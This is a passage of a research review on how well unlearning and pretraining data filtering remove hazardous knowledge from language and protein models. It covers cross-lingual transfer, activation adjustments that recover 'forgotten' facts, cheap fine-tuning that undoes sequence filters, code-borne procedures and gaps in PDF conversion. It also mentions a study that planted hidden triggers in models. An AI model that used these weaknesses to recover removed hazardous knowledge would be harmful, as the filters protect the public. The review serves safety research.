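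The model trained on the full Persian text scored 46.6%. When Oji and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned a fact's subject, the score fell to 32.4%. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no difference. The original English model, which had not been trained on Persian, scored 26.0%, so little of the knowledge had transferred from English.

Transfer depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in English. For subjects that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times, the model correctly answered in Persian about half of the facts it got right in English. For subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times, it did little better than a model with no Persian. Well-known facts may therefore be much easier to retrieve from another language than obscure ones.

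Oji and colleagues also removed only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer. The score then fell to 40.0%, less than half as far as when they removed every mention of the subject. They suspect that the model inferred the facts from neighbouring sentences. A pretraining filter that looks for explicit statements of a fact could fail in the same way.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on two languages at a time. They added 2,048 invented facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and varied how often each fact appeared in each language, from never to 1,000 times. They then fitted this equation to the results:

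accuracy in A = α + β<sub>A</sub>*N*<sub>A</sub> + β<sub>B</sub>*N*<sub>B</sub>

*N*<sub>A</sub> and *N*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of times the fact appeared in languages A and B, and each β is the accuracy gained per appearance. The ratio β<sub>B</sub>/β<sub>A</sub> gives the value of reading a fact in the other language compared with reading it in the language of the test. It would be 100% if the two were equally useful and 0% if nothing crossed over. Gaber and colleagues average the ratio over both directions:

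| Training languages | Model size (parameters) | Value of reading a fact in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 360 million | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 7 billion | −1.5% |
| English and Arabic, with Arabic words replaced by English ones | 360 million | 12.6% |

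At 5.9%, a thousand documents in one language would be worth about 59 in the other. Gaber and colleagues made two copies of English by giving every token a duplicate and encoding half the text with each set of tokens. More surprisingly, the model shared essentially no facts between the copies, even though they had the same grammar, words and subject matter. The small negative values are noise around zero.

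Sharing returned when the researchers tied together part of the numerical representation of each pair of matching tokens. Tying 20% raised the value to only 8.6%, while tying 50% raised it to 82.7%. For real languages, replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent, while keeping Arabic word order and grammar, also helped. Writing Arabic in Latin letters did not help, although romanising Hindi had helped forgetting spread in Lizzo and Heck's tests.

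Gaber and colleagues conclude that models learn and store the same fact separately in each language. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because a model that held one shared copy but couldn't express it well in Arabic would also score poorly. Xiang's Qwen, for example, scored poorly when it answered in German about facts taught in English. Having the model choose between given answers reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

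*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) suggests that a model can store a fact either once or once per language. The study trained small models on artificial languages and varied the properties of the data. All the models recalled facts perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but their recall in another language ranged from 40% to 100%. Only models that developed unified representations early in training recalled facts well in another language. Models tended to keep languages apart when the languages were easy to distinguish and knowing the language helped predict the content. Both conditions are common on the web, where Persian and English pages look different and often cover different subjects.

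### What changes inside an unlearned model

Studies often describe language models as processing text in three stages. Early layers convert the words of any language into internal representations. Middle layers work with concepts, which look similar whatever language the question is in. The last layers turn the result into words of a particular language. If this description is right, unlearning that changed the middle layers could affect every language, while unlearning that changed only the last layers might merely stop the model from giving the answer.

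Xiang and colleagues tested this by giving a model the same question in English and in another language and comparing the activations at every layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. The similarity stayed high through most of Qwen's layers and dropped near the end, as the model shifted toward output in different languages. When they instructed the model to answer both versions in English, the drop was much smaller.

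After unlearning, the similarity between languages barely changed in the early and middle layers and changed mainly in the later ones. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning left the shared representations largely intact and suppressed the answers near the output.

Similarity between languages can stay the same even if both representations move, as long as they move together. In another of their analyses, Chinese questions produced clearly different activations before and after unlearning as early as layer 10, so the middle layers did change somewhat, even if the similarity between languages remained. Unrelated questions also had high cosine similarity, so a high absolute value is weak evidence that two questions lead to the same fact.

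The same analysis showed that the model's activations after unlearning still differed from those of the original Qwen, which had never seen the invented authors. Xiang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the knowledge remained. But the unlearned model was still supposed to know 198 of the 200 authors, so its activations should differ from the original's even if it had completely forgotten the other two. A copy of the original trained on only those 198 authors would have been a fairer comparison.

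The recovery experiment is more convincing. Adjusting the model's internal activations while it answered brought back about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. The adjustment contained no information about the forgotten authors, so the answers must still have been in the models. Random adjustments of the same size recovered much less. Some of the lost answers also came back in the other languages.

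These percentages are upper limits for this adjustment, because Xiang and colleagues tuned its strength on the forgotten facts themselves. The adjustment also required access to the model's internals, which ordinary users of a hosted model don't have. The half of Qwen's knowledge that wasn't recovered may not be gone, since a better adjustment might have found more. The results show that a model can appear to have completely forgotten facts in English while still storing many of them.

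### Subspace projection

If the knowledge survives unlearning, another approach is to look for it in the weights and remove it there. Lizzo and Heck did this with their earlier method UNLEARN, which uses subspace projection. UNLEARN identifies the subspace, or set of directions, in which the weights change when a model learns the unwanted material. It sets aside the directions that other tasks also need and removes the rest from the weights.

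Suppose a model stores a fact in three weights with the values 4, 2 and 2. English and Russian share the first weight, while the second serves only English and the third only Russian. If the strength of an answer is the sum of the weights that serve the question's language, it is 6 in both languages.

To remove a direction *u* of length 1 from the weights *w*, the method computes:

*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *u*)*u*

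The dot product *w* · *u* measures how much of *w* lies along *u*. English questions use the direction (1, 1, 0), which has to be divided by √2 to give it a length of 1. Removing it subtracts (3, 3, 0) and leaves (1, −1, 2). The table also shows the effect of removing the shared direction or the English-only one:

| Direction removed | Remaining weights | English strength | Russian strength |
|---|---|---|---|
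| None | (4, 2, 2) | 6 | 6 |
| The one English questions use | (1, −1, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| Shared | (0, 2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| English only | (4, 0, 2) | 4 | 6 |

Removing the direction used for English questions eliminates the English answer but only halves the Russian one, because the two languages' directions partly overlap. The Russian answer would also disappear if the directions were identical, and wouldn't change if they were at right angles.

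#### Results in seven language and script variants

Lizzo and Heck translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese and added romanised versions of the last two, which made seven variants including English. They tested seven methods on several families of models, each time trying to remove 20 of the 200 authors. A method passed if TOFU's statistical test gave a p-value above 0.1. They say the test compares the unlearned model with the original one, but a high p-value would then mean that nothing had changed, so they presumably used TOFU's normal comparison with a model trained only on the retained data.

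These results are for Llama 3 after unlearning in English. FLAT adjusts the training loss using only the forget set, and KL minimisation is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on the retain set. "Ability kept" compares TOFU's overall measure of other knowledge with its value before unlearning.

| Method | English p-value | English ability kept | Spanish p-value | Spanish ability kept |
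|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimisation | Below 0.001 | 86% | Below 0.001 | 9% |
| Gradient ascent | Below 0.001 | 0% | Below 0.001 | 0% |
| KL minimisation | Below 0.001 | 0% | Below 0.001 | 8% |
| Gradient difference | Below 0.001 | 94% | Below 0.001 | 8% |
| NPO | 0.029 | 37% | Below 0.001 | 16% |
| FLAT | 0.084 | 98% | Below 0.001 | 71% |
| UNLEARN | 0.257 | 97% | 0.197 | 86% |

Lizzo and Heck emphasise that most methods fail outside the language used for unlearning, but every method in this table except UNLEARN also fails in English. Of the methods that fail, only NPO and FLAT come close enough to succeeding in English for their much lower Spanish results to be evidence about transfer.

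A model can also fail the test without remembering the facts. Gradient ascent left the model with no measurable ability, which is why its answers differed from the reference model's. Preference optimisation and gradient difference left less than a tenth of the model's Spanish ability, so their failures in Spanish may have the same cause. UNLEARN is clearly the best of these methods, but the other methods' results are weak evidence that the facts survived in Spanish.

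UNLEARN had limits too. For Aya-23, an open multilingual model, the results after unlearning in English were:

| Tested in | p-value | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.315 | 92% |
| Italian | 0.263 | 88% |
| Spanish | 0.248 | 81% |
| Chinese, romanised | 0.153 | 81% |
| Hindi, romanised | 0.149 | 78% |
| Chinese | 0.046 | 54% |
| Hindi | 0.040 | 65% |

The method passed in every variant written in Latin letters but failed in the other two, where it also did the most damage. Unlearning transferred less well in the opposite direction, with p-values in English of 0.008 after unlearning in Hindi and 0.0005 after unlearning in Chinese.

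Unlearning in all the other variants together raised the p-value to 0.201 for Hindi and 0.124 for Chinese, so both passed. The other variants probably included the romanised version of the same language, so these results may not show strong transfer to a held-out language. For Hindi, unlearning in the romanised version alone already gave 0.178.

#### Removing the shared part

Lizzo and Heck next compared the subspaces they had found for each language and separated the part they all share from the part specific to each. When they removed the shared part, the model passed the forgetting test in every language and kept most of its other abilities. They write in their abstract that this removal "harms all languages", but in their detailed results they describe successful forgetting rather than general damage. Removing the part specific to one language caused forgetting almost only in that language.

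This is the most direct evidence for a shared form of a fact. It also suggests that a model needs both parts to answer, since removing either one prevented recall in a given language. The shared part might still include something other than the facts, such as the style of TOFU's questions, which was the same in every translation. The method excludes directions that unrelated tasks use, which should reduce this problem.

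Even if the shared part contains the facts, the result offers little support for an English-only forget set. Lizzo and Heck found the shared part by comparing subspaces from several languages, which required examples in each language. When they used only English examples, the model still failed the forgetting test in Hindi and Chinese. A developer could perhaps identify the shared directions once, using harmless facts in many languages, and then reuse them with English examples of the unwanted knowledge. It is an open question whether those directions would be the same for different facts.

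### What different kinds of storage would mean for a developer

The studies of training data mostly suggest that models learn facts separately in each language, while the measurements inside models suggest that representations are shared across languages. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing a shared way of processing questions with a shared store of facts. A model could process an English question and its Russian translation in much the same way, yet have learned the answer only from English documents, or separately from English and Russian ones.

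The experiments also differ in how the models learned the facts. Gaber and colleagues gave small models many of their facts in both languages during pretraining. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned a much more extensively trained model, mostly teaching it each fact in one language, so it had no separate copy in another language to learn from. Models trained on real data may share a famous fact between languages but tie an obscure technical detail to the language of the few documents that describe it.

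If a model stores a fact once for all languages, unlearning in English may suppress only the English answer and leave the stored fact intact. In that case, adding Russian examples to the forget set would suppress the Russian answer too, but someone who can adjust the model's activations might still be able to recover the fact. A better remedy would be a method that alters the shared representation, for example by changing the middle layers.

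If a model stores a separate copy of a fact for each language, even a perfect edit of the English copy would leave the Russian copy intact, so the developer would also need Russian examples for unlearning. One advantage of separate copies is that a Russian document that a pretraining filter missed would add little to what the model could say in English, although the model could still give the information to anyone who asked in Russian.

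## Procedures stored in code and in biological sequence data

A procedure can be learned from a computer program that doesn't describe it in any human language. A developer who searches for documents by technical vocabulary can miss such a program, and translating the vocabulary won't help.

### How a script carries a procedure

Serial dilution is a school laboratory exercise in which students weaken a liquid, such as food colouring, in equal steps. This Python function makes a pipetting robot do it:

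```python
def run(d, n=6, a=100, b=900):
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        d.fill(i, b)
    for i in range(n):
        d.tip()
        d.move(a, i, i + 1)
        d.mix(i + 1, 5)
```

The first loop puts 900 microlitres of water into each of six tubes. The second loop starts at tube 0, which holds the colouring. The robot fits a clean tip, moves 100 microlitres into the next tube and mixes five times, then repeats this from each tube to the one after it. Each transfer dilutes 100 microlitres to 1,000, so tube *k* has (100 ÷ 1,000)<sup>*k*</sup> of the original concentration, and the sixth tube has a millionth.

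The order of the function calls gives the order of the steps, and the constants in the first line give the quantities. Each step is a tenfold dilution, but the file doesn't contain the number ten or the words *dilution*, *pipette* or *concentration*. A blocklist of those words would miss the file, just as the four-word list missed the bread script.

The script also leaves out the unit of volume, the name of the liquid that `fill` adds, and the reason the tip has to be clean. How much a model could learn from the script depends on what else its training data contains about the robot and its commands.

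In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) treats code as a way of storing knowledge, alongside speech, writing and the weights of language models. One example is a simplified radiotherapy program with two constants. The first, which describes how quickly water weakens the beam, comes from a physics reference table. The second comes from a single detector reading of 0.667 gray (the unit of radiation dose) at a depth of 10 cm. The program uses both to calculate the dose at any depth, including doses nobody had measured or written down, such as about 0.85 gray at 5 cm.

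Programmers copied the first constant from a written source, so a forget set of scientific papers might contain it. They obtained the second by running code, and no paper ever reported it, so such a forget set could not contain it. Monperrus also finds that this kind of knowledge makes up four in five of the lines that coding agents write. That figure mostly reflects how much of the agents' output is code, and Monperrus doesn't test what a language model learns from it.

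### What models learn from code

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents behind two models' answers to simple mathematics questions. They used influence functions, which estimate each document's effect on an answer. In simplified form:

influence ≈ *g*<sub>answer</sub> · *H*<sup>−1</sup>*g*<sub>document</sub>

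Here *g*<sub>answer</sub> and *g*<sub>document</sub> are the gradients of the loss on the answer and on the document, and *H* describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Without *H*, the expression is the inner product that Kim and colleagues used to predict how forgetting spreads. *H* is too large to compute for these models, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it.

Researchers ranked 5 million training documents by their estimated influence on the answers of two Cohere models, the 7-billion-parameter and 35-billion-parameter versions of Command R. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 that required calculation, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Seven of these documents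 contained programs, including a JavaScript function that divides *y*<sub>2</sub> − *y*<sub>1</sub> by *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>. Since the models explained their calculations in English, this suggests that a model can learn a method from code and use it in prose.

Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to slope questions with different numbers. Answers to different factual questions mostly relied on different documents. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the calculation questions. The models therefore seem to have learned a general method from many examples, and removing every document that contains a particular answer would probably leave that method intact.

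Material from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared about ten times as often among the most influential documents for calculations as expected by chance. Other code appeared about twice as often. But code was also overrepresented at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that most reduced the likelihood of the models' answers.

Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the training data and did not retrain the models without the slope programs to see whether the ability disappeared. They did run such a check on fine-tuning data, where removing the most influential examples hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on pretraining data by training small models with and without the relevant text. For facts that a model had learned only from that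 text, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. The method did better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86% for one, but the study did not include procedures. A program's high rank is therefore good reason to suspect, but does not prove, that the model learned from it.

Slopes are also an easy case because many textbooks explain them in prose. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that models learn language, code and informal mathematics faster if they first train on abstract data generated by simple rules. This is evidence about general skill, but only weak evidence about whether a model can learn one rare procedure from a few scripts.

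#### Learning a new function from prose or from programs

Experiments with unfamiliar software functions address that question more directly, because the model has to learn specific rules it couldn't have predicted. For *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) invented 161 changes to functions in Python packages, such as a new option that reverses the order of a sort. They fine-tuned small programming models either on a written description of a change or on short programs that used it, then gave them new programming tasks. A solution counted only if it passed its tests with the changed function and failed with the old one.

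| Model | Success before training | After training on the description | After training on programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 4.4% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 | 2.9% | 3.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 | 3.2% | 3.6% | 29.4% |

Training on the description taught the models almost nothing they could use in code. The comparison somewhat favours the programs, because they had the same form as the test tasks. In a smaller test, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5's success rate rose from about 3% to 9.6% after training only on programs for unrelated changes, and to 34.8% when the relevant programs were included. About a fifth of the improvement therefore came from practice with the format.

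In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) put information about unfamiliar functions in the prompt instead of training the model on it. A few lines of example code were the most useful single source. A programming model from Alibaba completed 67.2% of tasks when given examples of a function in use, 50.0% when given its source code, and only 3.2% when given a prose description of its behaviour. The last figure is so low partly because the description didn't include the function's name or parameters, and a model can't call a function without its name. Given the name and parameters but no description, the model completed 43.0%.

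### Unlearning code

Researchers who study unlearning in code have focused on copyrighted files, insecure programming, outdated functions and leaked passwords, not on hazardous procedures. Their results are still useful because they show what happens when methods designed for prose are applied to code.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, tested gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and FLAT. They trained CodeLlama to memorise 100 files from a public code collection, mixed with other code, and then used these methods to try to make it forget the 100 files. To test forgetting, they gave the model the first half of each file and compared its continuation with the real second half. The methods scored about 90% on forgetting, but the model's success on a standard set of programming problems fell by more than 60%. Some of the damaged models refused to write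 code, and others repeated line breaks or wrote programs with broken syntax.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the result to the strict rules of programming languages, which make a model's ability to code easy to disrupt. They may be right, but they did not run the same test on prose. None of the four methods used a retain set, and they chose the learning rates that produced the most forgetting. Gradient ascent can also ruin a model's ability with prose, as it did in Lizzo and Heck's experiments.

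In *Unlearning Trojans in Large Language Models*, Kazemi, Hussain and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning in English text and code. They planted hidden triggers in a small model that classified film reviews and in another that looked for defects in C code, then used gradient ascent to remove them. The review model ended with an accuracy of 79%, compared with 90% for a clean version. The code model ended at 46%, compared with 61% for a clean version and about 50% for guessing. The code model lost more accuracy, but the models and tasks were different, and the clean code model was not much better than guessing.

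#### Changing less of the model

To limit the damage, Jiang and colleagues developed PROD, which trains the model on a new set of probabilities. Suppose the next token in a copyrighted file has a probability of 0.60, and three alternatives have 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. PROD sets the first to zero and scales up the others to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. It then keeps only the most likely alternatives that together reach 0.80, here the first two, and rescales them to 0.625 and 0.375. Training on these targets teaches the model to write a plausible alternative, whereas gradient ascent only teaches it to avoid the original.

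Jiang and colleagues scored each method by how often its results were at least as good as a rival's on both forgetting and programming ability, and better on one. PROD scored 0.42 on copyrighted files, compared with 0.15 for the next best method, and 0.70 on insecure code, compared with 0.25. Its lead was much smaller on outdated functions, at 0.58 to 0.52. This was the only task in which the model had learned the material during its original training instead of in the experiment. It also involved the shortest pieces of code, which may explain why the other methods did less damage.

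PROD's success on copyrighted files depends on a definition of forgetting that would not suit a dangerous procedure. Jiang and colleagues measured whether the model repeated the original text, because copyright protects the expression of an idea and not the idea itself. By that measure, a model that wrote the same algorithm with different variable names could count as having forgotten it, even though renaming every variable in the dilution script, for example, would not change what the robot does.

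In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove secrets such as passwords and email addresses. They searched about 5.3 million Python files and found sensitive strings in 18% of them. Two small models had memorised such strings from about 7% of all the files. A string counted as memorised if the model predicted more of its tokens than it typically would in unseen code. That threshold was a little under half of the tokens, so the model could not necessarily reproduce the whole secret.

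CodeEraser applies gradient ascent only to the secret and trains normally on the surrounding code. With 32 files to forget at a time, it reduced memorisation in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 93.9% and preserved 99.99% of the model's programming score. Gradient ascent on the whole files reduced memorisation by 83.6% and preserved only 71% of the score.

A password is easy to target because software can find it and mark where it begins and ends, but a procedure is harder to isolate. In the dilution script, the number 900 means little without the number 100 and the calls that use them, and those calls are ordinary commands that the model needs for other tasks. A developer could mark the whole script for forgetting, but would then lose the precision that made CodeEraser work.

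### The missing test between prose and code

No published study seems to have measured whether forgetting transfers between prose and code in either direction. Jiang and Chu each used code for both the forget set and the test. The WMDP cybersecurity documents came from GitHub and mix code with explanation, and the benchmark's multiple-choice questions do not show whether a model learned from the code or the explanation.

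*CodeUpdateArena* tested whether models could apply what they learned from prose when writing code, and found almost no transfer. Forgetting might transfer just as poorly, so a prose forget set might leave a model able to write a script that carries out the procedure. But a model that learned the procedure only from prose might never have been able to write the script. Before unlearning begins, experimenters have to check whether the model can write it.

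Some evidence suggests that forgetting can depend on format even within English. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tested four methods on two models and found large differences between types of task. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on reworded questions about the same claims. Shao and colleagues found that rewording made little difference, so its effect may depend on the method or on how far the unlearning goes. Going from a question to a program is a much larger change than switching between these types of task or rewording a question.

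Researchers could settle the matter with invented recipes for a simulated kitchen robot. Each recipe would have an arbitrary order of steps and arbitrary quantities, so that a model could not guess them, and would exist both as prose and as a script. Copies of a model would learn the recipes in one form or in both, and a retain-only reference model would never see them. The most useful combinations would be:

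| Form in which the model learns | Forget set | Test | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose and code | Prose | Write a working script | Does forgetting in prose carry over to code? |
| Prose and code | Code | Answer questions in prose | Does forgetting in code carry over to prose? |
| Code | Prose | Write a working script | Can a prose forget set remove a recipe that the model learned only from code? |
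| Code | None | Answer questions in prose | Could scripts that a filter missed teach a model to explain the recipe? |

The simulator would run each script, and the researchers could calculate residual access from the share that worked. They should also score the steps, their order and the quantities separately, because one wrong number can make a script fail even if the model reproduces everything else correctly.

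They would also need to test recipes outside the forget set, to make sure that the model could still program. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) illustrates the risk of a test that is too hard. It taught models about a software library and then asked them to complete a line of code so that only the second parameter was set. Most of the models could not do this even for functions they already knew, so failing the test did not show whether they had learned the library. Finally, only half of the scripts should have descriptive names and comments, since a prose forget set may work better on code that shares its vocabulary.

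### Filtering protein sequences

Biological models learn from data that contain no words. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in millions of these strings, and can then help estimate how a mutation would affect a protein. The developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left many viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution.

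Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of filter in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained ESM-2-type models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of a large protein collection. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the collection. The widest removed all viral proteins and closely related proteins from other organisms, about 4.8%.

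In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, so the probability of the correct amino acid typically fell by about 15%. The narrowest filter raised the loss by 0.102, so removing about 40 times as many proteins had only 1.6 times the effect. The loss on other proteins barely changed.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got larger. In the 3-billion-parameter model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for other proteins. The model also became slightly worse at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds.

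The averages hide large differences between virus families. Retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for about 78% of the 3-billion-parameter model's decline in performance at predicting amino acids. On the mutation test, performance on some other families showed almost no decline. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. Their tests measure how well the models make scientific predictions, not their ability to cause harm.

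Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size but stayed below $80 even for the largest model. This estimate excludes finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that undoing the text filter by O'Brien and colleagues would also cost less than $100.

#### Labels for sequences and for prose

A text filter has to identify relevant documents by their words, but the database entry for an amino acid sequence normally records the organism it came from. Maiwald and colleagues could therefore select viral proteins using a standard classification of organisms, with some manual corrections, and find related proteins by comparing sequences. Neither step required translation or guessing which terms an author might use, so a sequence filter can come much closer to complete recall than a blocklist can.

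The completeness of the filter seems to matter in a simpler way for proteins than for text. When the filter removed only some virus families, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others, so they had learned each family largely from its own data. But removing every explicit statement of a fact from Oji and colleagues' Persian text often left the model able to answer questions about that fact.

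The label records where a protein comes from, not what it does, so a filter that removes all viral proteins also removes many harmless ones, such as those of viruses that infect only bacteria. It can also miss a protein from another organism that does the same job as a viral one but has a very different sequence. Selecting proteins by function would require judging each one, much as filtering text requires judging each document.

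## Tables, figures, scanned pages and recorded speech

Developers have to turn scanned pages, charts and lectures into text before a text filter can check them or a text-only model can learn from them. If the conversion loses a table, the filter can't find it and the model can't learn from it. But if the conversion keeps the table and garbles one important word, the filter may miss the table while the model still learns most of its contents.

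### From a PDF to training text

Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes this conversion in detail. FinePDFs is an open corpus of more than 3 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages, taken entirely from PDFs in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Suppose one of these PDFs is a paper about bread. The main text explains why the bakers varied their recipe, a table gives the weights, and a chart shows the oven temperature. A spreadsheet on the journal's website lists the loaves that failed.

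The crawl may save only part of the paper. Until April 2025, Common Crawl cut off files at 1 MB, which left 25.6% of PDFs incomplete in one 2023 crawl, compared with about 2% of web pages. Papers with many high-resolution images are the most likely to exceed that limit. Hugging Face tried to download 303 million files again and got 162 million. The spreadsheet never enters the corpus because it isn't a PDF.

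A PDF contains drawing instructions that give each character's position but not which characters form a table. Hugging Face used a small classifier to sort PDFs. Those with usable text went to Docling, a program that detects a page's layout and copies the text. Scans went to RolmOCR, a vision-language model that reads a picture of the page and costs much more to run.

The main text usually survives, without its page numbers and repeated headers, but tables are damaged more often. Hugging Face found that many had lost their headings or had misaligned columns. When it trained small models on different versions of the corpus, the version without tables scored best. Hugging Face suspected this was because only two of its tests required reading tables, so it kept the tables and cleaned up the worst ones. A developer who relied on the scores alone might delete every table.

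Docling copied text from charts as loose axis labels and numbers. Hugging Face removed such text if fewer than 80% of its characters were letters. A label reading "Flour 500 g" has six letters in eleven characters, or 55%, so this rule would remove it. On scanned pages, RolmOCR sometimes invented a fluent paragraph when the page was blank or contained only a picture. This affected about 0.1% of pages, and Hugging Face used a second model to find and remove them.

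A text filter normally runs on what is left after these steps. For the bread paper, that would be the main text, perhaps a table with no ingredient names, and nothing from the chart. The main text may be enough, because a filter that removes whole documents will also remove the table if it flags the main text. The greater risk is from files with little prose, such as data sheets, slides and supplements.

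A filter can also miss dangerous content in very long documents if it reads only part of them. Hugging Face's classifiers, which looked for spam and educational value rather than dangerous content, scored only the first 2,048 tokens of a document and, if it was long, the last 2,048. That would cover about a fifth of a 20,000-token manual. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues trained would avoid this problem because it read every chunk.

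Other pipelines keep more of the page. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to convert PDFs while preserving tables and equations, for $190 per million pages. A later version of the training data, hosted on Hugging Face, also includes basic descriptions of images. A filter might detect from a description that a chart shows oven temperatures, but the description probably wouldn't include the temperatures.

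About 94% of the pages in the main part of that training data are in English. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed olmOCR, used it on a collection that began with 238 million academic PDFs and kept only the English ones, according to the summary *olmOCR: Science PDFs*. The tool's standard test is also English-only, and its results may not apply to other languages, according to Voxel51's *olmocr bench* page.

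### How much lies outside the prose

*Viziometrics* (2016) counted about 6.9 million images in 494,663 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, or about 14 per paper after splitting composite figures into their parts. The count includes some tables that authors had supplied as images. It doesn't measure how much of the information in the images also appears in the text.

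*Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct measurement, based on 19 chemistry articles containing 2,149 reactions that human curators had indexed. Of these reactions, 88% appeared in a drawing or graphical table, some of them in the text as well. The other 12% appeared only in the text.

Chen and colleagues note that articles usually report failed experiments only in these graphics. They extracted conditions from 583 such tables in articles on photochemistry, and 21% of the conditions produced nothing. A small prediction model trained only on the best result from each table was 39 percentage points worse at picking the best conditions in new articles than one trained on the full tables, failures included. A forget set containing only the prose would probably lack this information.

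In materials science, the share varies with the kind of data. *Toward Reliable Ad-hoc Scientific Information Extraction* (2024) tested a language model on papers about alloys, where tables held the most data but figures and prose also held a good deal. Working from text alone, the model missed everything in the figures, two thirds of the data in tables and one third of the data in prose. In a second set of papers, on diffusion, tables held nearly all the data, and the model missed almost all of it. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) found that 34% of papers did not give the proportions of the concrete's ingredients in a table, so software that read only tables would miss them.

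#### Questions that only a figure can answer

Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, had biologists write questions that only one part of a paper can answer. For example, a question about a figure doesn't count if the main text also gives the answer. In some versions the model has to find the paper itself, and in others it receives the PDF or an image of the figure or table. These are the best scores on the leaderboard, Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, which Edison Scientific last updated in March 2026:

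| Where the answer is | Model finds the paper | Model receives the PDF | Model receives the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 85.1% | – | – |
| Table | 70.0% | 88.0% | 95.0% |
| Figure | 42.6% | 64.4% | 66.3% |
| Supplement | 36.8% | – | – |

When given the image, the best model could read almost any table but got a third of the figure questions wrong. Each figure score comes from 101 questions, so the difference between 64.4% and 66.3% is too small to be meaningful. Laurent and colleagues suspect that supplements are difficult because they come in many file types, including spreadsheets and separate figures.

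Newer models are probably better at this. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that isn't on this leaderboard, scored 79.7% without tools on an older, multiple-choice version of the figure test, according to *Section 6*, an online digest of the model's system card.

*BioMedArena* (2026) gave six models a set of research tools that return mostly text. Average accuracy rose from 10–25% to 50–65% on questions about tables, supplements and databases. On questions about figures, it rose by 13 points, to only about 26%. Text tools can therefore recover much of what is in tables and supplements, but little of what is in figures. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a system that retrieves biology literature for AI agents, but leaves figures, tables and supplements to future work.

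All these tests measure whether a model can look up information, not whether it learned that information in training. But documents in a training corpus must be converted to text in a similar way, so a text-only model has probably learned more from tables than from figures.

### Lectures and other recordings

Transcripts are an established source of training text. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open corpus, researchers hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels and collected over 1.1 million openly licensed videos, including lectures and tutorials. They transcribed more than 470,000 hours of this video with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. At 150 words a minute, that would be about 4 billion words. This is small next to the 3 trillion tokens in FinePDFs, but a lecturer may explain practical details that a paper leaves out.

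Some collections of transcripts contain only English. *Video Pre-trained Transformer* (2023) used Whisper's automatic language detection to discard videos in other languages. Whisper was also trained on far more English than other languages. *Kid-Whisper* (2023) lists 438,000 hours of English speech and 117,000 hours in 96 other languages, an average of about 1,200 hours each. Its transcripts in most other languages are therefore likely to contain more errors.

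Another 125,000 hours of Whisper's training data paired non-English speech with English text, which trained the model to translate. A developer could use it to turn a Russian lecture into English text, then search that text with an English blocklist.

Whisper's largest version got 2.82% of words wrong on a standard test of clear audiobook recordings. Its error rate on technical terms is probably higher, since they appear less often in its training data, but the overall rate doesn't measure them separately. If a 4,000-word lecture contained 20 blocklisted words and Whisper got only those wrong, its error rate would be 0.5%, but a blocklist search of the transcript would find none of them.

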